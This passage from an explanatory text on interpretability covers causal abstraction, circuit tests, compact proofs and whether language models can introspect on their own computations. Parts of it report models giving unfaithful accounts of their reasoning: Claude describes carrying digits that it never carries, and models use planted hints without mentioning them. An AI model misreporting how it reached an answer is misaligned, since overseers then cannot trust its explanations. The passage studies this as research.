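An explanation of a language model leaves out nearly everything the model does. "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" describes two steps, while the model carries out a vast number of multiplications. An explanation can omit details and still be true, as when an engineer explains how a calculator adds by describing carrying, without mentioning voltages. But a short account can also fit the behaviour and be false, as the split-brain patient's did when he talked about cleaning out a chicken shed. Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it matches the computation that produces the behaviour, and they have proposed several ways to test this.

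### Swapping one step of a sum

The most exact standard is causal abstraction, which Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined in 2019 and Atticus Geiger and colleagues adapted to neural networks. It compares a network with a simpler algorithm that is supposed to describe it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, restate the definition. There has to be a map, τ, that translates states of the network into states of the algorithm and leaves out no state of the algorithm. Every change that a researcher may make to the algorithm must also match a change to the network with the same effect:

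τ(network after the change) = algorithm after the matching change.

Suppose a network takes three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and has two hidden units, which for simplicity keep negative numbers:

*u* = *a* + *b* + 3*c*

*v* = *a* + *b* − *c*

The network's output is the average of *u* and *v*, which is always *a* + *b* + *c*. The account to test is that the network first computes *S* = *a* + *b*, then adds *c*.

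Neither unit contains *S* by itself, but a researcher can calculate it from both, because *S* = (*u* + 3*v*)/4 and *c* = (*u* − *v*)/4. She can therefore change *S* and leave *c* alone. In an interchange intervention, she runs the network on one input but gives one step the value it has on another:

1. On 1, 2 and 3, the network has *u* = 12 and *v* = 0, so *S* = 3 and *c* = 3. The output is 6.
2. On 4, 6 and 8, it has *u* = 34 and *v* = 2, so *S* = 10. The output is 18.
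3. She goes back to the first run, sets *S* to 10 and keeps *c* at 3. This makes *u* = 10 + 9 = 19 and *v* = 10 − 3 = 7.
4. The network finishes from there and outputs (19 + 7)/2 = 13.

The account predicts 10 + 3 = 13, so it passes. If she had used 0, 3 and 8 in the second step, *S* would have stayed at 3, and the output would have stayed at 6, as it should.

A rival account, "add the last two, then the first", also gives the right total for every input. But the network's hidden values are *u* = 12 and *v* = 0 whether the input is 1, 2, 3 or 2, 1, 3. The last two numbers add up to 5 in the first case and 4 in the second. Since the hidden values are the same in both cases, nobody can use them to swap in a 5 rather than a 4. The rival account is therefore false of this network, although no test of the network's answers would show it.

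Researchers can't work out such formulas by hand for a real network. Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, instead trains an "alignment map", which serves the same purpose as the formulas for *S* and *c*. Training continues until swaps in the network have the effects that the algorithm predicts. Researchers then try new swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. Replacing Texas features with California features in the Dallas prompt was a similar test.

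### Removing everything else

A simpler test is to disable everything outside a proposed circuit. The circuit is sufficient if the network still does the task, and necessary if the network fails when the circuit itself is disabled instead. The small circuit that Gao and colleagues found for closing quotation marks passed both tests.

To disable a neuron, a researcher has to replace its value with another. If the replacement is zero, the network may fail for reasons unrelated to what the neuron does, because the later layers may never have received a zero from it in training. Some researchers instead use the neuron's average over many inputs, or its value on a different input.

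A circuit can pass both tests and still give a misleading account. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a toy network that takes two binary digits, *x* and *y*, and outputs *y*. It has six parts, and its output is the exclusive-or of them all:

| Part | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | *y* | *x* | *x* | *x* xor *y* | *x* xor *y* | 0 |

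Equal digits cancel under exclusive-or, so part 2 cancels part 3, part 4 cancels part 5, and *y* is left. Part 1, which copies *y*, is sufficient by itself, and it is necessary because the network always outputs 0 without it. But parts 2 and 4 together are also sufficient, because *x* xor (*x* xor *y*) is *y*, and necessary, because without them the network again always outputs 0. This second circuit compares *y* with *x* and then undoes the comparison.

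Removing parts from the full network one at a time shows what is wrong with both accounts. The account that uses only part 1 implies that removing part 2 would make no difference, but removing it changes the output to *x* xor *y*, which is wrong whenever *x* is 1. Removing part 1 refutes the account that uses parts 2 and 4 in the same way. A true account has to mention the pairs that cancel, and neither small circuit contains them.

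Researchers usually prefer small circuits because they are easier to understand, but it is hard to test whether a circuit could be smaller. Suppose a circuit made of parts 1, 2 and 3 outputs *y*, and removing any one part breaks it. Someone who tested only single removals would think she needed all three parts, but she could remove parts 2 and 3 together, because part 1 outputs *y* on its own.

Another measure is how much of the network's behaviour an account fails to reproduce. For the network that adds modulo 113, the cosine formula left 5% of the variation in the scores unexplained. This remainder is informative only if researchers leave it out when they test the account, rather than adding it back as a local replacement model does.

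These tests usually rely on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues checked whether circuits that pass on a sample also work on slightly different inputs. They searched for circuits in image classifiers by removing one part at a time, as long as the circuit's scores stayed close to the full network's. One version of the search compared the scores on sampled images. The other used a verifier, a program that can prove that two networks' scores never differ by more than a set amount on any input in a given range. The ranges here were small neighbourhoods around real images.

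| Images | Sampled circuits that held throughout the range | Average parts, sampled | Average parts, verified | Average time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the verified circuits held, and they were only slightly larger than the sampled ones. The sampled circuits took less than a second to find, but most failed on some image close to those they had passed on. Hadad and colleagues also found circuits by setting the disabled parts to zero or to an average, but only 33% to 63% of these held when the parts could take any value they might have on nearby images. Verifiers can't yet handle networks the size of a leading language model, so most research on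 such models still relies on samples.

No test has become standard. Barez and colleagues propose a protocol that judges an explanation on five dimensions.

### Several accounts of one network

Other networks have the same problem as the toy network with six parts. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to try every candidate explanation. They found different circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, different algorithms that aligned perfectly with the same network, and different places in the network where one algorithm fitted equally well. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes a similar problem in language models, where researchers can find different circuits for one behaviour depending on how they analyse the model.

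Perhaps nobody should expect a single explanation of a network. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true division into parts, and they think it isn't necessarily a defect if one dictionary lists a few broad features and another lists many narrow ones.

This is a good answer when the accounts are compatible, as a description of a computer's gates is compatible with a description of its program. It does not help when the accounts predict different results from the same intervention. On one account, part 1 produces the output and part 2 is irrelevant. On the other, parts 2 and 4 produce it and part 1 is irrelevant. These can't both be true, and removing one part was enough to show that neither was. When two accounts of a network conflict, researchers can look for an intervention that would have a different result under each, and should be cautious about both accounts until they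 have tried it.

### When the map does the work

The alignment map is another possible source of error. Suppose the network that adds three numbers has a third hidden unit, *w* = *a* − *b*, which the output ignores. The whole input can now be recovered from the three hidden units, so a map can calculate *b* + *c* from them. On the input 4, 6, 8, *b* + *c* is 14. Putting that value into the run on 1, 2, 3, with *a* and *b* unchanged, gives *c* = 12, *u* = 39, *v* = −9 and an output of 15. The rival account also predicts 1 + 14 = 15, so it now passes, although the network calculates its output exactly as before.

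Sutter and colleagues proved a much more general result. If an alignment map may be arbitrarily complicated, every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, under the weaker definition that most researchers use in practice. That definition considers only swaps of values that real inputs can produce. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that the network has enough room to match the order of the algorithm's steps. It also assumes that every layer keeps all the information about the input, and that every possible answer can be reached from some activations in each layer. The rival account failed for the network with only *u* and *v* because that network loses some of the information about its input.

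In outline, the map can recover the input from the activations and carry out the algorithm's steps itself. After a swap, it can set the activations so that the network outputs the answer the algorithm requires. The network then passes the test even though the map did the computation.

A proof that such maps exist does not guarantee that training will find them, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether it would. They first used a small network that had learned, almost perfectly, to tell whether two pairs of items were alike, meaning that both pairs matched or neither did. With linear maps, which only multiply by constants and add, two plausible algorithms fitted the early layers well and the third layer much worse. A researcher might have concluded that the network does the matching early. With more complicated maps, both algorithms fitted every layer almost perfectly, so that conclusion depended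 on the choice of map. One algorithm even reached more than 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights, where guessing would get about half right.

The second task used language models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million weights. In a typical sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to somebody, and the model has to supply "Juana". The algorithm determines the order of the names and then picks one. The two smallest models never learn the task, yet the researchers could still match the algorithm to them. They could also match it perfectly to models of every size with random weights, which can't be using the algorithm because they haven't learned anything.

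Even with the complicated maps, accuracy stayed around 50% for one algorithm, which stores the first item of the first pair and then works out the answer in a single step. The researchers think their map was too small, since the network does seem to keep the information. The theorem therefore guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can find it with reasonable effort.

### Restricting the map

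The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps. In the Pythia model with 410 million weights, the linear map's accuracy rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did, whereas the most complicated map was almost perfect from the start. This suggests that the linear map was detecting something the model had learned. Linear maps can also handle some curved representations. The network that adds modulo 113 represents each number as a position on several circles, and a linear map can read off the cosines and sines.

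Networks might not store everything in a linear form. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, but reports no known case of researchers finding a non-linear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained language model. Some representations seem non-linear only because researchers chose the variables poorly. A network trained on the board game Othello at first seemed to represent the board non-linearly, but Nanda and colleagues found a linear representation when they labelled each piece as the current player's or the opponent's rather than as black or white. Linear maps can also mislead. Sutter and colleagues sometimes found that a linear map scored higher than the model itself did on the task, and the rival account of the network with *w* passed with a linear map.

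A better safeguard is to test the map on a new kind of input. When the researchers trained complicated maps on sentences with one set of names and tested them on sentences with other names, accuracy was low, apparently because the maps had learned facts about particular names. A map that finds something the model really uses should work for any name the model can handle. The test inputs have to differ enough from the training inputs, because the same maps did well on new sentences that used familiar names.

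Researchers can also try the method on a network with random weights, much as Shiu and colleagues shuffled the fly's wiring. If an algorithm fits the random network as well as it fits the trained one, the fit is not evidence about what training produced. Researchers can also count the map as part of the explanation. "The model detects the order of the names" is a short account, but if it is true only under a map that is itself an eight-layer neural network, the account is incomplete without an explanation of the map.

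*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents a way to estimate whether two models have the same interpretation without first interpreting either, and demonstrates it on toy models and pretrained language models. If such estimates are reliable, a researcher who has explained one network could use them to judge whether the explanation probably applies to another.

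### How hard the search is

Even with a perfect test, researchers would still have to find the circuit. A network with six parts has 2⁶ = 64 possible circuits, counting the empty one. A network with 50 parts has about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, and a computer testing a million per second would need about 36 years to try them all.

Cleverer methods avoid trying them all, but Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that many precise questions about circuits are intractable. No method can answer these questions quickly for every network unless a very widely held conjecture in computer science is wrong.

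The result covers every network, including any designed to be difficult, and trained networks may be easier. Hadad and colleagues, for example, used a step that is intractable in general but that existing programs often solve quickly. Still, the result means that any fast method for all networks must give up some guarantee.

Adolfi and colleagues propose a weaker standard that takes fewer tests to meet, under which a circuit must work and contain at least one part it can't do without. To find such a circuit, a researcher can line up the parts and search by repeated halving for a point where removing one more part stops the circuit working. With 1,024 parts, this takes about 10 tests. Going through the parts one by one takes 1,024 tests, and repeating that until every remaining part is essential can take about a million. But in the six-part toy network, parts 1 to 5 meet the weaker standard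 even though four of them cancel one another out.

For large models, researchers mostly accept approximate methods. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents one called CircuitLasso. The computation it needs grows with the number of pairs of components (4,950 for 100 components) rather than with the number of possible circuits. This makes it fast enough to look for circuits in a large model, but each circuit still has to pass the tests of faithfulness.

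### Paying for what an account leaves out

Checking a network on every possible input requires no understanding of it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked how much shorter the check becomes for someone who understands the network. They trained 151 small transformers from different random starts to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of inputs. The researchers then wrote 102 kinds of proof that guarantee a minimum for a model's accuracy.

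There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations.

The models are easy to describe. Each has a single attention layer, which gives more weight to larger numbers. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so 60 gets about 41 times as much weight as 57. The model then copies whatever got the most weight. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the researchers removed the part of the attention that depends on order, the average accuracy was 99.93%.

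Each further piece of this account allows a shorter proof. Because attention takes a weighted average, the researchers could prove that a model that is right on certain simple inputs is also right on others. To cover 9, 4, 7, 2, for instance, they can check inputs such as 9, 4, 4, 2 and 9, 7, 7, 2, which contain at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs use the fact that larger numbers get more weight whatever the last number is, and that one simple pattern describes the attention almost completely.

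| Proof | Operations | Numbers left unexplained | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 1.1 billion | 99.92% |
| Check only simple inputs | 34 million | 16,384 | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention depends on size | 2 million | 8,192 | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention calculation further | 2 million | 4,096 | 31.6% |

The operations and unexplained numbers are rounded to powers of two. "Numbers left unexplained" is how many numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the model's behaviour completely if the account were right. Trying every input explains nothing, so they would need a score for each of 64 answers on each of nearly 17 million inputs, or 1.1 billion scores.

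The real accuracy is 99.92% in every row. The guarantee falls because a proof has to hold in the worst case for anything left unexamined. When researchers disable the parts outside a circuit, they choose fairly harmless values such as zeros or averages. A proof in effect has to hold even if those parts take the most harmful values they could have, so a gap in the account lowers the guarantee.

Knowing where a part of the model hardly varies can make a guarantee much stronger. In the third proof, Gross and colleagues split such a part into its average, which took little computation, and a small correction. Without this step, the guarantee drops from 70.2% to 34.9% for about the same number of operations.

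They also compared models to see whether a more faithful account gives a better guarantee. Some proofs treat attention as a single pattern and ignore the remainder. Among proofs of the same kind, models with a smaller remainder generally got better guarantees. In the clearest case, the size of the remainder accounted for about 41% of the variation between models. This supports using guarantees to grade explanations, although other things evidently affect the guarantees too.

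The main obstacle is that small errors accumulate. Suppose an account leaves out 10,000 tiny effects, each of which adds or subtracts 1 at random. They mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 100. A proof that doesn't include how they cancel must allow for a total of 10,000. Gross and colleagues met this problem when they simplified each of several matrices separately. The actual error was small, but the worst possible error was so large that the proof guaranteed nothing. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If so, an account could be good enough for almost any practical purpose and still be impossible to turn into a useful proof. They suggest that researchers might settle for arguments about the typical case instead of the worst.

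Later research has extended the method. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends it for any mechanistic explanation, however researchers found it, because it tests accuracy and simplicity together. The paper lists further studies by Wu and colleagues in 2024 and Jaburi and colleagues in 2025. *Modular addition without black-boxes* applied the method to a layer of neurons, which the models that find the largest number don't have. Hadad and colleagues' verified circuits are a related advance, but they cover small neighbourhoods of images rather than all possible inputs. None of these proofs covers a model close to the size of a working language model.

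### What could carry over to brains

Compact proofs need every weight and an exact list of inputs, and nobody has either for a brain. Even the complete map of a fly's neural connections does not include their strengths.

Tests of necessity carry over best to brains. Biologists silence neurons and watch what the animal stops doing, though the microprocessor example showed how easily they can misread the result. The full test of sufficiency would require disabling the rest of the brain, which would usually incapacitate the animal. An interchange intervention is possible in a limited form. A researcher could record the activity that one picture causes in a group of neurons, recreate it with light while the animal looks at another picture, and check whether the animal behaves as her account predicts. She can't reset the brain to exactly the same state, as she could a network, so she would have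 to predict averages over many trials.

The warnings about maps apply equally to brains. Neuroscientists often compare a brain with a computer model by looking for a linear map from recorded activity to the model's features. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports that some neuroscientists think arbitrary linear maps are too permissive, while others think they may be needlessly restrictive. Researchers can easily adopt the safeguards used for neural networks by testing the map on kinds of pictures they did not use to fit it and checking whether an untrained model fits the brain just as well.

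Better recordings would not remove the problem of search. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) prove in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* that explaining thought by working upwards from the circuits that carry it out is intractable, even if many other obstacles disappear, and that no efficient method can guarantee an approximate answer either. As with artificial networks, the proof is about the worst case, and real brains may be easier to explain. Neuroscientists still have reason to begin with something an animal can do, as Lappalainen and colleagues began with motion, and to test a few accounts of how the animal does it rather than search through every possible circuit.

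## Whether language models can report their own workings

If a system could explain how it works, researchers could skip much of the work of finding out for themselves. Psychologists can check people's explanations of their answers only against behaviour, but researchers can compare a language model's explanation with a record of its computation.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, and the woman who added 27 and 48 described it too.

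The attribution graph for the sum shows a different method. One group of features responded to the rough size of the two numbers and led to a feature for "the sum is near 92". Another group responded to the last digits, 6 and 9, and led to a feature for "the sum ends in 5". Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so the model can reach the right answer without carrying. The researchers found the same features when they traced the 95 in the conversation where they had asked for an explanation, so the model had not switched to the school method there.

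To learn what each feature responded to, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They then suppressed features in the model itself as it added 36 and 59. Without the feature for the 6 in 36, the answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the last digits had been 9 and 9, and the features for rough size stayed mostly the same. Suppressing the features for rough size did not affect the last-digit features. But suppressing the feature for the 9 in 59 gave 91, although the same reasoning would suggest 92.

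The model's explanation was partly right, because it seems to have memorised that 6 + 9 ends in 5. But the researchers found no step that carries a 1. They think the model learned to explain addition by imitating its training text, where people write about carrying. It learned to add separately, through the adjustments that reduced its errors, so nothing forced its explanation to match its method.

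Other models may also add without carrying digits. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes one that splits a sum into smaller sums and does them in parallel. For 6 + 8, it separately works out the remainders when the answer is divided by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4.

### What would count as introspection

A model's description of itself can be true without introspection. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) gives the example of a model that calls itself a transformer because its developers trained it to. It would say this whatever was going on inside it. To count as introspection, a report has to be caused by the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. It should also be more accurate than an outsider's guess from the same behaviour, the standard Nisbett and Wilson set for people.

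Lindsey adds two stricter requirements. The state must not influence the report through text the model has already produced, because any reader could infer the state from that text. The model must also represent the fact that it is in the state, instead of just turning the state into words. Suppose a researcher asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that make it produce the word "love". The model may begin "I am thinking about" in response to the question, then produce "love" because the neurons make that the most likely next word. The sentence would be true, and the state would have caused it, but the model would not have recognised its state before finishing the sentence.

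Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that accurate reports alone cannot show that a model meets this last requirement. A programmer could write a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of the activations exceeds a threshold. The rule might be very reliable, but it wouldn't involve a model of the system's own states. It would still be useful to someone who wants to learn how a network works, but it would answer only one question, and people hope that introspection will answer questions nobody prepared for.

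### Whether a model can predict itself

People can often predict what they would order in a new restaurant better than a friend who has watched them order many times. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether language models have a similar advantage. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and a second model on the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did, which suggests that it had information its behaviour alone did not reveal.

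The model may have got this information by running through the situation internally and using the result, as Binder and colleagues acknowledged. A woman who imagines reading a menu finds out what she would choose in much the same way, and she may still not know why.

A 2025 study by Song and colleagues found that models had no advantage in reporting on themselves. It asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared their answers with the probabilities they assigned to the sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than other models' answers matched them.

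Other researchers reported in 2025 and 2026 that models could predict facts about their own activations. Li Ji-An and colleagues gave a model short descriptions of actions, each with a label they had calculated from the model's activations when it processed that description. The model then did well at labeling new descriptions, which would seem to require access to its activations.

Singh and colleagues repeated the test with a simple classifier that had access only to the model's input, before any layer had processed it. Given the same number of examples, the classifier did at least as well as the model. The activations depend on what a description means, so the labels do too. When the researchers made the labels depend on an arbitrary direction in the activations, with no connection to meaning, the model did little better than always guessing the more common label.

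They found a similar problem in a study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. In that study, a prompt contradicts something the model knows, for example by claiming that the capital of France is Rome. The model had to predict, on a three-point scale, how strongly its activations favoured each answer. The table compares its accuracy with that of a classifier that received only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome".

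| Model and answer | Model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, known answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, contradicting answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, known answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, contradicting answer | 42% | 50% |

The comparison with the classifier shows that an outsider could have made the predictions about as well as the models did, so the results are not evidence of introspection. The comparison doesn't show how the models made their predictions, because the classifier learned from up to 450 examples and each model saw only 30.

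### Reports that training text could not supply

In 2025 Dillon Plunkett and colleagues found a way to rule out answers that merely sound plausible. They trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features, such as the size and kitchen of a house. The models then reported those weights accurately. Because the weights were random, the models could not have learned them from text written before the experiment, and guessing from what people usually care about would have given wrong answers.

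Plunkett and colleagues point out that the models may have stored the weights as facts about themselves instead of observing their own choices as they made them. A person who remembers that she has always hated small homes has the same sort of knowledge.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) looks for a difference between true and false reports inside the network. The researchers trained models to choose on behalf of fictitious characters with fixed preferences. After enough training, the models could also describe the preferences accurately, though nobody had trained them to. In models with accurate reports, the parts that contributed to the choices were more similar to those that contributed to the reports. Someone could use this similarity to judge how far to trust a report without understanding what the report is about. The researchers claim this only for their restricted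 setting.

In 2025, Belinda Li and colleagues trained models to explain their own computations, using explanations from existing interpretability methods as the correct answers. The models learned to describe what their features represent, how their activations affect one another and which words in a prompt influenced the answer. A model generally explained itself better than a different model could explain it, even when the other model was more capable. This is evidence that a model has privileged access to information about itself, which others lack. But the advantage may only mean that a model can interpret its own activations more easily because it already uses the same directions for the same features. And since the training explanations come from an outside analysis, a model can also learn that analysis's mistakes.

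### Concepts that researchers put there

In all these experiments, researchers had to work out which state a report should describe. Lindsey, in work first published in 2025, solved this by creating the state himself. To find a pattern for "bread", he recorded a Claude model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average over similar prompts about other words. If two activations are 5 and 1 for bread and average 2 and 1 for the other words, the pattern is 3 and 0. At a strength of 2, he would add 6 and 0 to those activations while the model answered a different prompt.

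In that prompt, the researchers told the model that they could inject thoughts into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A second model graded the answers. To succeed, an answer had to be coherent, report an injected thought and identify the concept. It also had to report the thought before using the word for the concept, so that the model could not have learned of the thought by reading its own output.

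Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials with no injection, it never reported one, and neither did any of the other released Claude models. Zero in 100 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, still far below 20%. To check whether the injections just made the model more likely to answer yes, Lindsey injected the same patterns during unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The model did not answer yes more often.

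Most trials failed. In one, with "ocean" injected, the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger injections often made the model talk about the concept without reporting anything unusual. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without mentioning injections, the share of positive answers rose from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 answers seemed connected to the concept. Even in the successful trials, he can verify only that the model reported an injection and named the right concept. Other claims, such as that a thought felt "intrusive", may be confabulated.

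In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as if the model had written it, and then asked about the word without asking the model to introspect. The model normally called the word an accident. If he had also injected the pattern for "bread" into the earlier activations, the model usually accepted the word as intended and sometimes gave a reason for it. The model apparently used its earlier activations to judge whether the word was its own. When Lindsey had altered those activations, it wrongly accepted the word, much as people defend a choice of photograph that they never made.

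### Detecting that something is wrong

Only Anthropic can inject anything into the Claude models Lindsey used, so outsiders could not repeat the experiment on them. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, instead used two models with public weights, making more than 61,000 injections into a Qwen model and more than 26,000 into a Llama model. They concluded that these models can detect that something is unusual but can't identify the injected concept. Claude had the same limitation in some of Lindsey's trials. When he injected random patterns at high strength, Opus 4.1 reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials, but the words it named had no discernible connection with the patterns.

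Singh and colleagues asked whether the models were detecting injections specifically. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B had passed a version of Lindsey's test, Llama by a margin that would make it much better at introspection than Claude. In one condition, the researchers left the activations alone and began the prompt with an instruction to be obsessed with a certain concept. Both models often classified the instruction as an injected thought. When the researchers added "a manipulation of the text" as a possible answer, neither model could reliably tell text manipulations from injections.

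This is strong evidence that these two models do not recognise injections specifically, but weaker evidence that they have no access to their own states, as Singh and colleagues accept. A model might detect a change in its state without knowing that an injection caused it, just as a ship's passenger can know she is dizzy without knowing whether the cause is the ship or an ear infection.

Models can learn to do much better. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that after Rivera and Africa gave models a small amount of extra training, the models detected up to 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of the concepts, with no false alarms. The test used concepts that were not in this training. The paper suggests that models have more introspective ability than they usually show, but the training might instead have created a new mechanism for this one task.

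Two other studies make it harder for a model to get the answer by reading its own output. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that a model could still detect concepts injected earlier in the text, even though the injection stopped before the model produced a word. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) describes experiments that changed the activations at one of several positions without changing the visible text, and counted only the first piece of the model's answer. It also reports a "gate" and a "router" in the network that influence whether the model reports a change and which position it names. Evidence of this kind can show how a report arises, which Singh and colleagues say researchers will need to know to settle whether it involves introspection in the strong sense.

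### The words a model is ready to produce

If a model can report some of its activity, researchers would want to know which part. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Gurnee and colleagues in July 2026, tries to identify that part, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper borrows the idea of a workspace from a theory of the brain. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* notes that Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed this theory. It holds that many specialised processes run separately, and that people become aware of something when it enters a shared workspace that all the processes can use.

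Gurnee and colleagues' method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in one layer's activations affects the model's score for each word, at that point or later in the text. Suppose that raising an activation by 0.1 raises the score for "soccer" by 0.3 in one text and by 0.1 in another. The effect per unit is 3 in the first text and 1 in the second, so the average is 2. The researchers averaged over 1,000 texts to remove effects peculiar to any one of them. Apart from some rescaling, the scores are then

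scores = *W* × *J* × *h*,

where *h* is the layer's activations, *J* contains their average effects on the final layer, and *W* is the model's own table for turning the final layer into word scores. The highest scores give a list of words that the model is ready to produce if the occasion arises.

When the researchers told the model to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" was high on the list just before the answer. They swapped the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby" in the activations, and the model answered "Rugby". To test whether any representation of a sport would have worked as well, they split the pattern for each concept into a part made of up to 16 of the lens's word directions and a remainder. The word part accounted for only 6% or 7% of the pattern's variance. They then made swaps of equal size with each part, in fourteen categories of concept.

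| What the researchers exchanged | New item among the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| The lens's directions for the two words | 88% |
| The word parts of the two patterns | 59% |
| The remainders | 5% |

When they also stopped the remainder from affecting the word directions in later layers, the remainder's effect fell to zero. In a version of Lindsey's experiment, the model often named a concept when they injected its word part, but seldom when they injected the remainder.

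Some of this result is built into the method. The lens picks out directions that make the model produce certain words, so changing them should change the words, as the researchers acknowledge, and the remainder should have less effect. But the method did not guarantee that the same directions would take part in silent reasoning. The researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither number appeared in the text.

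A further experiment suggests why models can use information that they do not report. The researchers gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model gave an adjective, but the word "adjective" never appeared in the lens. When they asked for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" appeared in the lens while the model was still reading the passage. The model used the grammar correctly both times, but the word for it entered the workspace only when the question was about grammar.

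Claude's rough estimate of 36 + 59 may be similar. If the features for "near 92" affect the answer without entering the workspace, the model could use them without being able to report them. Nobody has shown that this happens, and it would not explain the 3² − 2 example, where the intermediate number did enter the workspace. Nisbett and Wilson's distinction may fit both cases, if a model can report contents such as "nine" but not the process that produced them.

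Some states seem to go unreported even when a report would be easy to produce. In experiments described in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers gave a model an internal state associated with pain. The state changed the model's behaviour, and the researchers could still detect it at the point where the answer forms. They could also train the model to name the state without error. Without such training, the model reported the state no more often than in matched control trials, with one exception, an excess of 2.2 percentage points. A sceptic could say that models report what their training text leads people to expect. The result at least suggests that a model's failure to report a state is poor evidence that the state is absent.

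### What a report can add

Models, like people, are especially unreliable when reporting influences that do not look like reasons. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a study in which the correct answer to every example question was listed first. The models began to favour the first answer, much as shoppers favoured the stockings on the right. When researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt, models used the hints but usually did not mention them in their written reasoning.

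Reports still take much less work to produce than graphs, since a model can describe in seconds how it reached its answer. Barez and colleagues list "introspective interpretability", in which models interpret themselves, as one of their six orientations, and they include procedures for validating the reports. A report is least useful when researchers can't test it on the model's weights. When they can, it helps most if they don't know what to look for among the billions of weights.

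A false report can also help if it is specific enough to test. Claude's story about carrying and the graph lead to different predictions. Suppose a researcher replaces the feature for last digits 6 and 9 with one for last digits 1 and 1. If the model adds by carrying, there is now nothing to carry, so the tens come to 3 + 5 = 8 and the answer should be 82. If it combines a rough size with a last digit, the answer should be the number near 92 that ends in 2, which is 92. The change from 95 to 98 fits both accounts, because 9 + 9 also leaves a 1 to carry.
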